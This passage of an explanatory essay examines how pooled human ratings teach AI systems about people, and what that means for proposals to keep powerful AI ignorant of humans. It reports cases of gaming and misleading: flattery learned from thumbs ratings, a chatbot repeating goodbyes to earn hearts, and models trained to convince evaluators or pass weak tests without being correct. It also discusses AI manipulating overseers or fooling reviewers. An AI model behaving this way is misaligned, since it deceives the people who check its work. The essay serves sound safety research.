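# What AI systems learn about people in general from pooled ratings and feedback

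## AI designed to know little about people, and where feedback reaches it

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on human judgement. People choose between two answers or press a thumbs-up button, and developers combine very large numbers of these judgements into a single training signal. This teaches a chatbot which answers people tend to like, so it can learn a good deal about users in general without keeping a record of any of them.

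One proposal in AI safety is to make powerful AI less dangerous by keeping it ignorant of people. Such an AI would be very good at physics or engineering but poor at predicting what a person will believe, approve of or fall for. Pooled feedback is a problem for this proposal if it teaches the AI to make those predictions, because wiping the AI's memory of individual users would not keep that knowledge out.

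Training a chatbot broadly involves two steps, which Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes in a public notice. In pre-training, a model processes huge amounts of text until it can predict the most likely next word. The result is a base model, whose output nobody has yet rated. In post-training, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and human reviewers judge them for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. Reviewers cannot read every answer used in training, so developers commonly build a second model, the reward model, which learns from pooled feedback to predict how well people will rate an answer. The model that writes the answers and is trained to get high scores is the acting model.

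A human model is any part of an AI system that predicts what people want, approve of, believe or do. The term follows *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019), which separates what people want on reflection from the procedures they use to judge whether they are getting it, such as approval, or what looks good to someone short of time. The paper uses "human models" for models that capture these procedures, and its example is a highly accurate model of people's yes-or-no approval of described outcomes. A reward model comes very close to that example, since it predicts which outputs people rate highly. It is a narrow kind of human model because it models approval and need not contain anything about how to change a person's mind.

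### Three proposals for restricted systems

A restricted system is an AI meant to be capable in some technical field while knowing little about people. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes one called a "behaviorist genie". A genie here is an AI that carries out tasks on command, and the designers of a behaviorist genie bar it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. The name alludes to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, which avoided talk of what goes on inside the head. The genie is allowed to understand material objects and technology extremely well; Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* mentions the ability to invent and deploy nanotechnology. It is not allowed detailed models of its users, its programmers or distant superintelligent AIs, and possibly not of itself. The hope is that it could still perform a few feats large enough to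 change the world's situation, without being able to manipulate its programmers and without simulating people in such detail that the simulations could suffer.

Arbital sketches two ways to build such a genie. It might be free to modify itself, with an internal check that detects when a problem is about to require modelling minds and sends that problem to the approved models. Or it might run on known algorithms and never improve itself, with capabilities its designers chose so that it could do little modelling of people. The internal check would be hard to build because it would have to recognise every attempt to model a human, including attempts to model something else that humans had partly affected. Human ratings are a clear example of such a thing. Approval by hand would also be difficult if the system proposed a new human-related subject every second, since someone would have to check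 each one.

Kumar and Garrabrant asked for more practical research on AI that works well without human models, because nearly all the safety engineering work that they could see relied on such models. They offered no design themselves. Two of the approaches they list, recursive reward modelling and value learning, include human modelling in their basic setup. The systems they had in mind would be allowed to know everything about a well-specified task that does not depend on people, such as proving theorems or manufacturing with atomic precision, but not to model human preferences, approval or habits of thought. The main attraction is that people can trust their own inspection of a design more when the machine that made it never learned what looks good to them.

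The essay acknowledges that this would be hard. One of its examples is an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city, a task that can hardly be stated without saying something about the people who will use it. Even abstract puzzles contain traces of the people who wrote them. It is also not obvious what to do with an excellent theorem prover, since having one does not by itself produce a future that people would want. Kumar and Garrabrant nonetheless thought the choice worth making early. They think an AI trained in a virtual world generated by a program is much less likely to form models of humans than one that learns from human text and video, and they argue that a project should model people very well or not at all.

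The most concrete version of this idea is "STEM AI" (for science, technology, engineering and mathematics), which Hubinger (2020) describes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Developers train the model only on abstract problems from those fields and use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting a model's internal workings, to make sure that it is not reasoning about anything outside this sandbox. It is meant for work such as protein folding and nanotechnology, and Hubinger thinks the economic gains could exceed those from any other form of advanced AI. Because STEM AI must not reason about humans at all, it cannot help align other AI systems with human intentions, a use many safety researchers care about. Hubinger also notes that a model that reasons only about its sandbox could still create other models that reason about what lies outside it.

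The STEM AI proposal specifies the problems and the inspection but leaves open who or what scores the solutions. Kumar and Garrabrant recognized this issue and suggest that some results from research on human feedback might carry over if a purely algorithmic, independent system replaced the human source. That system could be a proof checker or a software test. A score that a program computes without human ratings is a checkable reward. Where no such program exists, someone has to judge the answers, and the questions about pooled feedback then apply to a physics AI as they do to a chatbot.

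### Four ways knowledge of people builds up

Information about a user reaches an AI system most directly within a single conversation. The model that writes the answers works from the text so far, so the user's spelling, mood and stated opinions can all affect the next answer. When the conversation ends, that information is lost unless another mechanism has saved it.

Products deliberately save information about a user from one session to the next. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the chatbot can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. These records belong to one account, and the user can review and delete many of them. If a user turns off the use of past chats, OpenAI schedules the information remembered from them for deletion within 30 days.

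If a restricted system keeps nothing about a user once a session ends, it cannot build up knowledge of that user across sessions, and what it can learn from any one conversation is limited. But knowledge drawn from many users enters the system through training, which the memory limit does not affect. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that developers give the model a prompt, rate its responses according to a set of reward signals, and then update the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. The update changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour towards everybody. The parameters contain no entry for each rater that an administrator could look up and remove, and erasing every rating after training would not alter the model.

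Pooling favours knowledge of people in general over knowledge of individuals. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the datasets open to analysis typically hold a prompt, two candidate responses and a label showing which one a person preferred. The usual assumption is that each label is a noisy sample of one stable preference. If that is right, a large enough collection approximates the shared preference, and the quirks of individual raters average out.

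In an experiment at Meta, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give a chatbot's message a heart. People often give hearts as a conversation winds down, and messages containing the word "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The researchers then trained chatbots to score well on predicted hearts. In the version that weighted hearts most heavily, the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some chats the model said goodbye turn after turn. The model had learned a shallow pattern in when people in general give hearts, which required no knowledge of any particular user.

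Commercial products explicitly separate memory from training. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* says that memory governs how ChatGPT personalises responses, that other controls decide whether users' content may improve its models, and that "These are separate settings." A user can switch memory off but leave training on, as it is by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans. Users can also keep memory on and opt out of training, but if they then press thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation attached to that rating. A temporary chat stays out of both memory and training. This protects the person using it but barely changes what the system learns from pooled feedback, because losing one rater hardly moves the average taste of millions.

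The last route for feedback is from one model generation to the next. Anthropic states that it may reuse training material for newer versions of its models, so a rating of one model can help train a later one. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, reports that some of the training data was synthetic text from Anthropic models not on the market, and that the data may include employees' use of internal versions. If feedback shaped the model that wrote the synthetic text, some of the preferences it learned can reach the newer model indirectly, without any new ratings.

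Selecting between designs has a similar effect, through a process Kumar and Garrabrant call "outer-loop optimisation". When inspectors find a flawed design, developers reject it, debug the system and try again. Over many rounds, this favours versions whose flaws the inspectors fail to notice, and it can happen even if no human judgement enters training. They consider the pressure weaker than training directly against a human model, which seems right because a developer makes few choices between versions, while a training run makes an enormous number of small adjustments. Limiting a system's memory does not prevent inheritance through either training or selection.

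### Where pooled feedback comes from

Feedback traditionally comes from paid annotators, who compare or grade answers according to written guidelines. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, quotes Anthropic's account of the data behind its Claude 4 models, which included material from data-labelling services and paid contractors. The guidelines make annotators' judgements more uniform, but the model then learns partly what the guidelines' writers wanted. Han and colleagues give this as their reason for turning to ordinary users, whose priorities may differ from those of trained experts.

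Users give feedback most directly through buttons. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to an update of GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* still lists thumbs ratings among the feedback the company may train on. Anthropic (2026) likewise lists user data from feedback and bug reports among the training data for Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026.

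Users rarely press feedback buttons. At Meta, about one chatbot message in a thousand received a heart, so to train their reward model, Han and colleagues had to increase the share of those messages to up to a tenth of a dataset of one million examples.

Public voting sites collect comparisons from volunteers. On Arena, a user types a prompt, reads responses from two models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both bad" (*Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records*, 2026). The site uses the votes to evaluate models, but a developer who tunes a model to win votes is still training it on pooled feedback.

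Usage signals don't require anyone to rate anything. Han and colleagues mention whether a user continues the conversation, the sentiment of the next message, and whether the user comes back the following day. They chose hearts over these partly because a heart is easy to interpret, and they warn that long-term behaviour such as continued use is much harder to predict from particular responses. But after controlling for other differences between users, they found that a rise of ten percentage points in a newcomer's rate of giving hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up the figure was 5%. These are correlations, and they may arise because people who already like a chatbot both praise it and return to it.

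Developers also use people's reactions to choose between finished versions of a model. In an A/B test, different groups of users get different versions and the developer compares the results. OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. It launched the sycophantic GPT-4o update partly because the users who tried it seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

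Meta's reward model could predict the results of such tests. Han and colleagues had it score ten successive chatbot versions on the same 10,000 prompts, and its average scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often users gave heart reactions in live tests. None of those versions had been trained directly on heart reactions. So the reward model had learned something about users that held for chatbots other than the ones it was fitted to, though only about one reaction on one company's product. Han and colleagues recommend using such scores, alongside other checks, to decide which versions to release.

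### Three positions

People disagree about what this means for restricted systems. Some argue that pooled feedback defeats the design, because any system trained on people's approval acquires a model of people, however little it remembers and whatever subject it works on. Others think the task matters more than the source of the feedback, so a system that learns physics from human ratings will pick up far less about people than one that learns to sell. Still others argue that safety should not depend on keeping AI ignorant of people, because it will learn about them by some route and safeguards have to work on a system that understands them well.

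## How ratings from many people become one model of approval

All three positions accept that a system learns something about people from pooled feedback, but what it learns depends on how developers turn thousands of judgements into one score. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats this as a statistical problem in which each answer has a hidden value to people, their choices are noisy evidence of that value, and the developer tries to estimate it from those choices.

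### From comparisons to a score

A rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a public dataset of feedback on chatbots, someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking the latest sources. Developers ask for comparisons because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, especially on matters of tone or politeness, where no single answer is correct.

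Other raters give scores. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported from leaked documents that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. The contractors score several versions of a reply from one to seven, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*. Scores for two replies to the same prompt amount to a comparison, so one method can handle both scores and comparisons.

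Each of these records involves two people, the user who wrote the prompt and the contractor who judged the reply, but the method doesn't require identifying either. Contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove names, addresses and phone numbers beforehand, though it concedes that some personal details get through. Contractors do see a summary of the user's past interactions with ChatGPT, so they may judge partly by what suits that user. The fitting step uses only the prompt, the winning answer and the losing one. Even where a dataset includes ID numbers for its raters, the standard model ignores them. Liu and colleagues point out that this model assumes every rater's choices come from the same underlying preferences.

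The developer then looks for scores that would explain the choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry model. This dates from 1952, and statisticians also use it to rank sports players from the results of their matches:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A and B are two answers to the same prompt, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater picks A. The reward r(A) is a single number for how strongly the raters as a group favour A, and r(B) is the same for B. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. The formula converts the difference between the two rewards into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability is 50% when the rewards are equal, about 73% when r(A) is 1 higher than r(B), and about 95% when it is 3 higher.

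A program estimates the rewards, which nobody observes, by searching for the values that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. A reward is meaningful only relative to other rewards, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between them. Adding 10 to every reward would leave the probabilities the same.

The reward model has to predict approval for answers that people haven't compared, because the model it helps train keeps writing new ones. Developers therefore build it from a language model. They remove the last layer, which predicts the next word, and replace it with one that outputs a single number, the reward. The rest of the network converts the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers that represent features of the text (4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA). In the simplest version,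 the reward is a weighted sum of that list. Training on a person's choice between two answers therefore also changes the predicted reward of other answers with similar features. If people choose the answer that agrees with the user often enough, the reward model will tend to score agreement highly in conversations that no human has rated.

The last step is to train the acting model against these scores. The reward model is only an estimate, and an acting model trained to maximize its scores without limit may learn to exploit its mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the version that training started from. The objective is the average reward minus τ (tau) times the drift, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence, so a larger τ penalizes drift more. In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, Han and colleagues had the acting model write four answers to each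 prompt and updated it towards the one that scored best. A run took about 10,000 steps, with 128 examples in each.

Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the reward model and trains the acting model directly on the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula still applies, but the reward is now implicit in how much more likely the acting model is than its starting version to write a given answer. This matters for a restricted system because a developer can at least delete a separate reward model after training, whereas with direct preference optimisation the model of approval exists only inside the acting model.

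### Ten thousand people with one choice each

Suppose 10,000 people each state an opinion and read two replies, one that agrees with them and one that corrects them. Each person chooses once, and 6,000 choose the reply that agrees. The rewards fit these choices best when the formula gives agreement a probability of 0.6. This happens when the reward for agreeing is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the reward for correcting.

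If the 10,000 are a random sample, the result is precise. The standard error of a proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.6 × 0.4/10,000), or about 0.005. The usual margin is two standard errors either way, so the rate in the whole population is very probably between 59% and 61%, and the reward gap between 0.36 and 0.45.

Pooled votes contain almost no information about any one person when each person votes only once. In one possible population, everyone chooses agreement 60% of the time. In another, 60% of people always choose agreement and the other 40% always choose correction. About 60% of the votes would be for agreement in either population, so nobody could tell the two apart from the votes. But someone who has chosen agreement once would have a 60% chance of choosing it again in the first population and would always choose it again in the second.

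Removing one of the 10,000 people barely changes the result. The rate falls from 0.6 to 0.59996 if that person chose agreement, and rises to 0.60006 if they chose correction. Whatever the split, removing one person cannot move the rate by more than 0.0001. Formal privacy guarantees build on limits of this kind. Removing a random half of the people would typically move the rate by about half a percentage point. Bringing it down to 50% would require removing 2,000 people, all of whom chose agreement. A company could therefore honour thousands of deletion requests and still have a nearly exact measure of how much people like agreement, unless the people who asked had unusual tastes.

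Single votes matter more when someone uses the scores to pick a winner. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, studied votes from the public site Chatbot Arena and found that removing two of the 57,477 votes changed which model came first. Two versions of GPT-4 were almost tied, and the second-place version moved into first when two of its losses, to models ranked 43rd and 45th, were removed. On MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert raters, they had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes to change the leader.

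This does not undermine the 10,000-person calculation. Huang and colleagues searched for the most influential votes, so deleting votes at random would have far less effect. A tiny change in two nearly equal scores can also reverse their order, but a reward model learns from the size of the gap between scores.

### Which errors pooling removes

A rater in a generous mood may let some flattery pass, while an irritable one marks it down. If such influences are independent and push ratings up as much as down on average, they largely cancel when many people's ratings are pooled. Pooling does not remove a bias that most raters share, however many raters there are.

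*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* expresses this in a formula. Let p_s be the probability that a rater prefers a given answer while in state s, where a state might be calm, tired or upset. The training data do not record the states, so the reward model has to fit the average over them:

p̄ = E_s[p_s]

Here E_s means the average over all the states that raters were in, weighted by how common each was. In the simplest case, a fraction f of the choices come from raters in an altered state that changes the probability by δ (delta), and the rest come from raters whose probability is p₀. The average is then

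p̄ = p₀ + f × δ

The number of raters does not appear in this formula, so hiring more of them does not shrink the shift. In one of the paper's illustrations, f is 0.2 and δ is 0.15, which gives a shift of three percentage points. The 60% in the example could then be a settled taste of 57% plus three points from the raters' state, and the 10,000 choices would not distinguish the two.

Correlation between raters causes a different problem. People who work for the same contractor, with the same schedule and material, may lean the same way, so 1,000 of them provide less information than 1,000 independent raters. The paper applies a standard correction, which divides the number of raters by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the size of each group and ρ (rho) is the correlation within it. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide about as much information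 as 48 independent ones. The 10,000 people in the example would be equivalent to about 480, and the margin of error would grow from one percentage point to more than four. Correlation makes the estimate less certain but does not in itself push it up or down.

The paper uses these formulas to support the hypothesis that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer replies that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation, and that chatbots may learn that preference. The hypothesis has not yet been tested. The paper's numbers are illustrative, and nobody has directly measured how strongly RLHF raters' choices correlate. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and it is unclear how well it applies to people who rank chatbot answers. A planned audit would put 200 prompts to publicly available models and check whether unusually strong validation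 appears when users are in distress but not when they ask neutral questions. Even a clear result would not show that the raters' strain was the cause. Showing that would require records of individual raters, which companies keep private, or controlled experiments on raters.

The formula applies whatever causes the shift. According to IBTimes Australia, the contractors in Project Lily work towards common targets, such as less flattery and fewer emojis. Pooling ratings preserves the effect of a shared instruction, just as it preserves the effect of a shared weakness.

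Whether a preference that raters share counts as an error depends on what the data are for. A developer who wants accurate answers will see the preference for agreement as a bias. It is still correct information about people, since most raters did choose agreement. Designers of restricted systems want to keep out this kind of knowledge about the weaknesses raters share.

Pooling loses information about how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when the data leave out facts that influenced the ratings, standard preference learning combines the ratings according to Borda count. This voting rule in effect ranks each option by how often it beats the others. If 6,000 people slightly prefer agreement and 4,000 badly want correction, the fitted gap is still 0.41 in favour of agreement, although a calculation that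 weighed strength of feeling might favour correction.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that estimate a range of possible scores for each answer, where a wide range can indicate that people disagree. Liu and colleagues describe reward models that estimate each rater's reliability or fit separate preferences for individuals and groups. These models should serve people with minority tastes better, but they contain more detailed information about how people differ. A designer who wants a system to hold little information about people has reason to prefer a crude average of everyone's ratings.

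### Reactions to a single answer

A thumbs-up or a heart rates a single answer, while a comparison ranks one answer against another. Han and colleagues therefore trained their reward model for hearts as a classifier, using single messages labelled 1 for a heart or 0 for none, each with up to ten turns of earlier conversation. They trained a separate reward model for helpfulness on annotators' comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry formula, and a third for safety. They used all three to train the acting model.

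When people compare two answers to the same prompt, the topic and the user's mood are the same for both, so their effects mostly cancel out. A heart is given to a single message, so topic and mood can still affect whether the user gives one. Hearts at Meta were concentrated in emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, so the classifier could learn when people give hearts as well as which messages they like. That helps explain why it came to reward goodbyes.

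A missing heart is also hard to interpret, because most users who leave none presumably have nothing against the message. Hearts come only from users who bother to press the button. Users seldom gave hearts to refusals, even when refusing was right, and the classifier sometimes scored refusals lower as a result. It was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones. Such reactions are a worse guide than comparisons to which answer is better, but they may contain more information about when people show approval.

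### Choosing between versions

Approval can shape a system even if no ratings are used to train it. Suppose a developer trains several versions of a model on checkable rewards alone, lets users try them all, and releases the one they like best. The users' reactions determine which version is released without changing any of its parameters.

Large user tests can detect very small differences in approval. Han and colleagues gave each of three versions at least a million prompts. The baseline version received about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages, and the test could just distinguish it from a version that received about 110.

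Companies routinely use people's reactions to choose between versions of a model. A ChatGPT update often combines many small changes that OpenAI has tested separately, and users' reactions help OpenAI decide whether to launch it, as they did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The site Chatbot Arena let some developers test many variants privately and publish only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta tested there before it released Llama 4.

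Choosing among versions can convey much less information than training. A choice among 27 versions carries at most log₂(27) bits, or just under five, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The training run at Meta involved over a million choices among four answers, each carrying up to two bits, although many of them must have given the same information. These numbers support Kumar and Garrabrant's view that selection is the weaker pressure.

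Results are similar for best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and a scorer picks one. According to *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), picking the best of n moves the output away from the model's usual behaviour by roughly ln(n) − (n − 1)/n when the model has many possible answers. This shift is measured on the same scale as the drift penalty in training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats the formula as an upper limit, which keeps rising slowly as n grows, from about 2.3 for 27 answers to 5.9 for 1,000.

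Selection can also only return answers that the model already produces, so its chance of finding a rare trick depends on how common the trick is and how many answers it chooses from. The theory concerns answers from one model and applies to versions of a model only by analogy, but rarity matters for versions too. If one version in a thousand were exceptionally good at pleasing users, a developer who tried 27 versions would have less than a 3% chance of including one that good.

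Selecting among versions of a system with a user test is therefore more dangerous when training has already taught them to please people. Versions of a physics system that learned from a proof checker would probably differ little in how well they please people, so the test would have little effect on that ability. Versions of a chatbot that learned from ratings have all been trained to please people, and the test will tend to select the one that does it best.

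## The view that pooled feedback defeats the design

A reward model is nearly the same as Kumar and Garrabrant's example of a human model, so a physics system trained on its scores learns from the kind of model the design was meant to exclude.

*Thoughts on Human Models* gives three main reasons to worry about a system that models people: people can no longer check its work independently, mistakes in building it become more dangerous, and it is close to a system that manipulates people. The essay is about human models in general, so applying it to pooled ratings requires assuming that the people who rate resemble the people who check the system's work.

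### Independent checks

In the essay's example of an AI that designs a city's transit system, the developers aren't sure the AI is safe, so they run it in a sandbox, first on data from an invented city and then on more outlandish data. The designs look reasonable and come with metrics and arguments in their favour. Kumar and Garrabrant think the developers' trust in them should depend on how the AI came to produce designs that look good. An AI that knows about transit but nothing about people has few ways to make a design look good except by making it good, while one that has learned what people approve of can also appeal to their tastes.

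They compare this to teaching to the test. If a student studies past papers instead of the material, the score reflects skill at passing tests, and the higher it goes, the less it reflects knowledge of the material. In their terms, a human model raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and human judgement, meaning that you can infer more about one from the other. Since the auditors also rely on human judgement, the audit is less independent.

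Invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose half of all designs are good, and reviewers pass 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 designs, they pass 450 good ones and 100 bad ones, so 82% of the designs that pass are good. Then suppose the system learns what reviewers like, and its bad designs pass 70% of the time. Reviewers now pass 450 good designs and 350 bad ones, so only 56% of those that pass are good. The reviewers are as careful as before, but their verdict gives only about 0.05 bits of information about whether a design is good, down from 0.40.

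The example leaves out that feedback may also improve the designs. With bad designs passing 70% of the time, the share of good designs would have to rise from 50% to 78% before a passing design was as likely to be good as it was originally. So the argument shows that training on ratings has to improve the work a lot to make up for the weaker check, but it does not prove that the training leads people to accept worse designs overall.

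Adding a second reviewer helps less than one might hope. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give a formula for the chance that an AI system and its auditor both miss a fault, and it works equally well for two reviewers. If each misses a fault with probability p, and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss it with probability

p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

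If each reviewer has a 70% chance of passing a bad design, two independent reviewers would both pass it 49% of the time. If their misses are perfectly correlated, both would pass it 70% of the time, and the second reviewer adds nothing. When a system has learned what reviewers in general like, its bad designs will tend to appeal to both. AI reviewers have a similar problem, because models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, according to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025).

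The essay recognises that rejecting flawed designs and rebuilding the system also favours versions that fool reviewers, though less strongly than training does. Suppose that one version in ten is persuasive enough that its bad designs pass review 70% of the time, compared with 20% for the other versions. Persuasive versions then make up 14% of those that pass one review and 42% of those that pass five in a row. This bias is real, but it takes several rounds to build up and requires some persuasive versions to exist already, whereas training on approval can create them.

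### Errors in building the system

Developers might have a sound theory of how to make an AI safe and still make a mistake in the code. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore want every system that differs slightly from the intended one to be safe too. A bug changes how a system uses what it knows, and they would rather the system misused knowledge about puzzles than knowledge about what people want. Their toy example is a bug that flips the sign of the objective, so that the system pursues the opposite of what its developers intended.

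In 2019, while OpenAI was training GPT-2, an early language model, on human ratings, a code change reversed the sign of the reward. The same bug reversed the penalty for drifting from the original model, so the text stayed fluent. OpenAI had told raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep at the time and noticed only when training had finished. Reversing a proof checker would have produced invalid proofs, but the reward model contained information about what raters most objected to, so reversing it produced that material.

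Obscene text from a weak model is only a nuisance. The essay concerns a far more capable system that pursues a wrong objective without limit, and it claims only that the worst outcomes become more likely if that system has a model of humans. Ratings of physics answers probably reveal much less about what people dread than ratings of conversations do, so the argument is weaker for a restricted system than for a chatbot.

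The essay also warns that if an AI cares about satisfying human values, an outsider could gain leverage over it by threatening to harm people. But this would work only on an AI whose goals refer to people's welfare, and training a physics system on ratings doesn't necessarily give it such goals.

### How close modelling people is to manipulating them

A system with a good psychological model of people could predict which mistakes they would make and which loopholes they would overlook. This would help it to hide its activities, break into secure computers or manipulate its overseers. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that modelling people is "very close to human manipulation in design space." One could read this as a prediction that a system which models people is liable to start manipulating them without warning.

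Garrabrant explained what he meant in a conversation with Rohin Shah of DeepMind, which Bensinger published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (2021). He thinks a spontaneous switch is more likely in a system that models people, but his main concern is that the two activities are too close for people inspecting a system's internal workings to tell apart. He guessed that after 20 years of serious effort, inspectors might be able to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people. He saw no hope of distinguishing a system that uses its knowledge of people to manipulate them from one that uses it as intended. He therefore favours a rule against all reasoning about people, which inspectors would have some chance of enforcing. He said this was his strongest reason for avoiding human models, and that the essay had left it out.

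Pooled feedback makes that rule much harder to apply, because there would be an innocent reason for a physics system trained on ratings to track what readers like. Suppose inspectors find that part of the system responds to how convincing an explanation will seem. They would have to work out whether the system uses it to write clearer reports or to make a flawed result look sound, a task Garrabrant considers hopeless. This seems to me the best argument on this side, because it applies even if the system has learned nothing from the ratings about changing people's minds. But it relies on Garrabrant's pessimism about inspection. Shah is more hopeful about oversight and thinks a system's task matters more than the source of its feedback. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objects to making safety depend at all on a system's ignorance of people.

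The rule cannot require a system to contain no information about people, since even abstract puzzles contain traces of their makers. Garrabrant said in the conversation that he did not intend mutual information as the test, and that the right concept may not exist yet. He gave the example of credit scoring, where developers can check whether a system's last layer reveals an applicant's race and train the system until it doesn't. He wanted a similar but much better test for thoughts about people. Without one, the essay's advice to model people very well or not at all doesn't make clear how little modeling counts as "not at all". Pooled ratings almost certainly add more information about people than a puzzle does, but neither author says how much would be too much.

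### Do raters resemble reviewers?

The calculation about transit designs assumed that the system had learned what its reviewers like. In practice, the ratings may come from contractors and chatbot users, while engineers check the designs. The audit argument works across these groups only if they share weaknesses, so that a flaw that gets past the raters also tends to get past the engineers. The worry about manipulating operators depends on the same premise.

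Even people who have never met may share weaknesses. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to one specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Later theorists explained this by supposing that some inputs are hard for everyone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) replies that human reviewers and AI builders learn from different data by different processes, so their errors should overlap less. That is a good reason to have people review an AI's work, but training the AI on human judgement removes part of the difference.

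Studies that compare lay people with experts find large differences. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had 94 American adults judge replies from GPT-5.6 to people who were venting or asking for advice. Two clinically trained raters had marked many of the same replies. Both trained raters saw the reply endorse the user's view of events or of other people in 30 instances, and a majority of lay raters noticed 18 of these. The lay raters also found replies about equally helpful whether the model played a friend or a therapist, although it endorsed more as a friend. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that crowd workers agreed poorly with experts and gave more favourable ratings.

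So a trained reviewer would catch some of the flaws that a system could learn to hide from the public. This counts against the premise, but less than it first appears, because Chi and colleagues counted only instances that both trained raters had noticed. The comparison therefore could not reveal flaws that everyone misses, which matter most for an audit. The trained raters also agreed only moderately with each other about endorsement (0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

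Experts agree with each other somewhat more in technical subjects. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Agreement was higher in science and law than in the arts. A model trained on these preferences matched the experts' choices on 65.7% of new pairs, so it predicted experts nearly as well as they predicted one another. That would help a system please an unfamiliar reviewer. But experts may agree more about science because they can check the facts, in which case accurate reports would also please them.

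Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the premise more directly. They built a reward model from votes on Chatbot Arena and used it to train a language model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. They then hired 35 other people through the freelance site Upwork, who had the story and three minutes to judge each answer. Training on the Arena votes made the model more convincing to these evaluators but hardly any more accurate. The evaluators accepted 46.7% of its wrong answers before training and 70.2% after.

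The experiment had serious flaws, however. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the code cut the stories so short that in about 87% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model wasn't given the story at all. When they fixed both problems and switched to a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. They did not repeat the test on human evaluators, and they still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, since real reviewers often can't check long documents.

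A narrower result still holds. Persuasive habits learned from one group's votes can work on other people when the system has little chance of earning approval by being right. A restricted system could face that situation on the hardest problems in physics, where neither it nor its raters can tell which answer is correct.

Wen and colleagues also ran a programming experiment that used no human ratings in the reward. They rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests. After this training, evaluators accepted 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%. Some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. Cut-off text affected this experiment too, in about a third of the problems, and may have inflated the result. But when Wen and colleagues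 rewarded true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often. Replacing raters with a program therefore protects the audit only if the program catches faults that the reviewers would miss.

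## The view that the task matters more than the source of feedback

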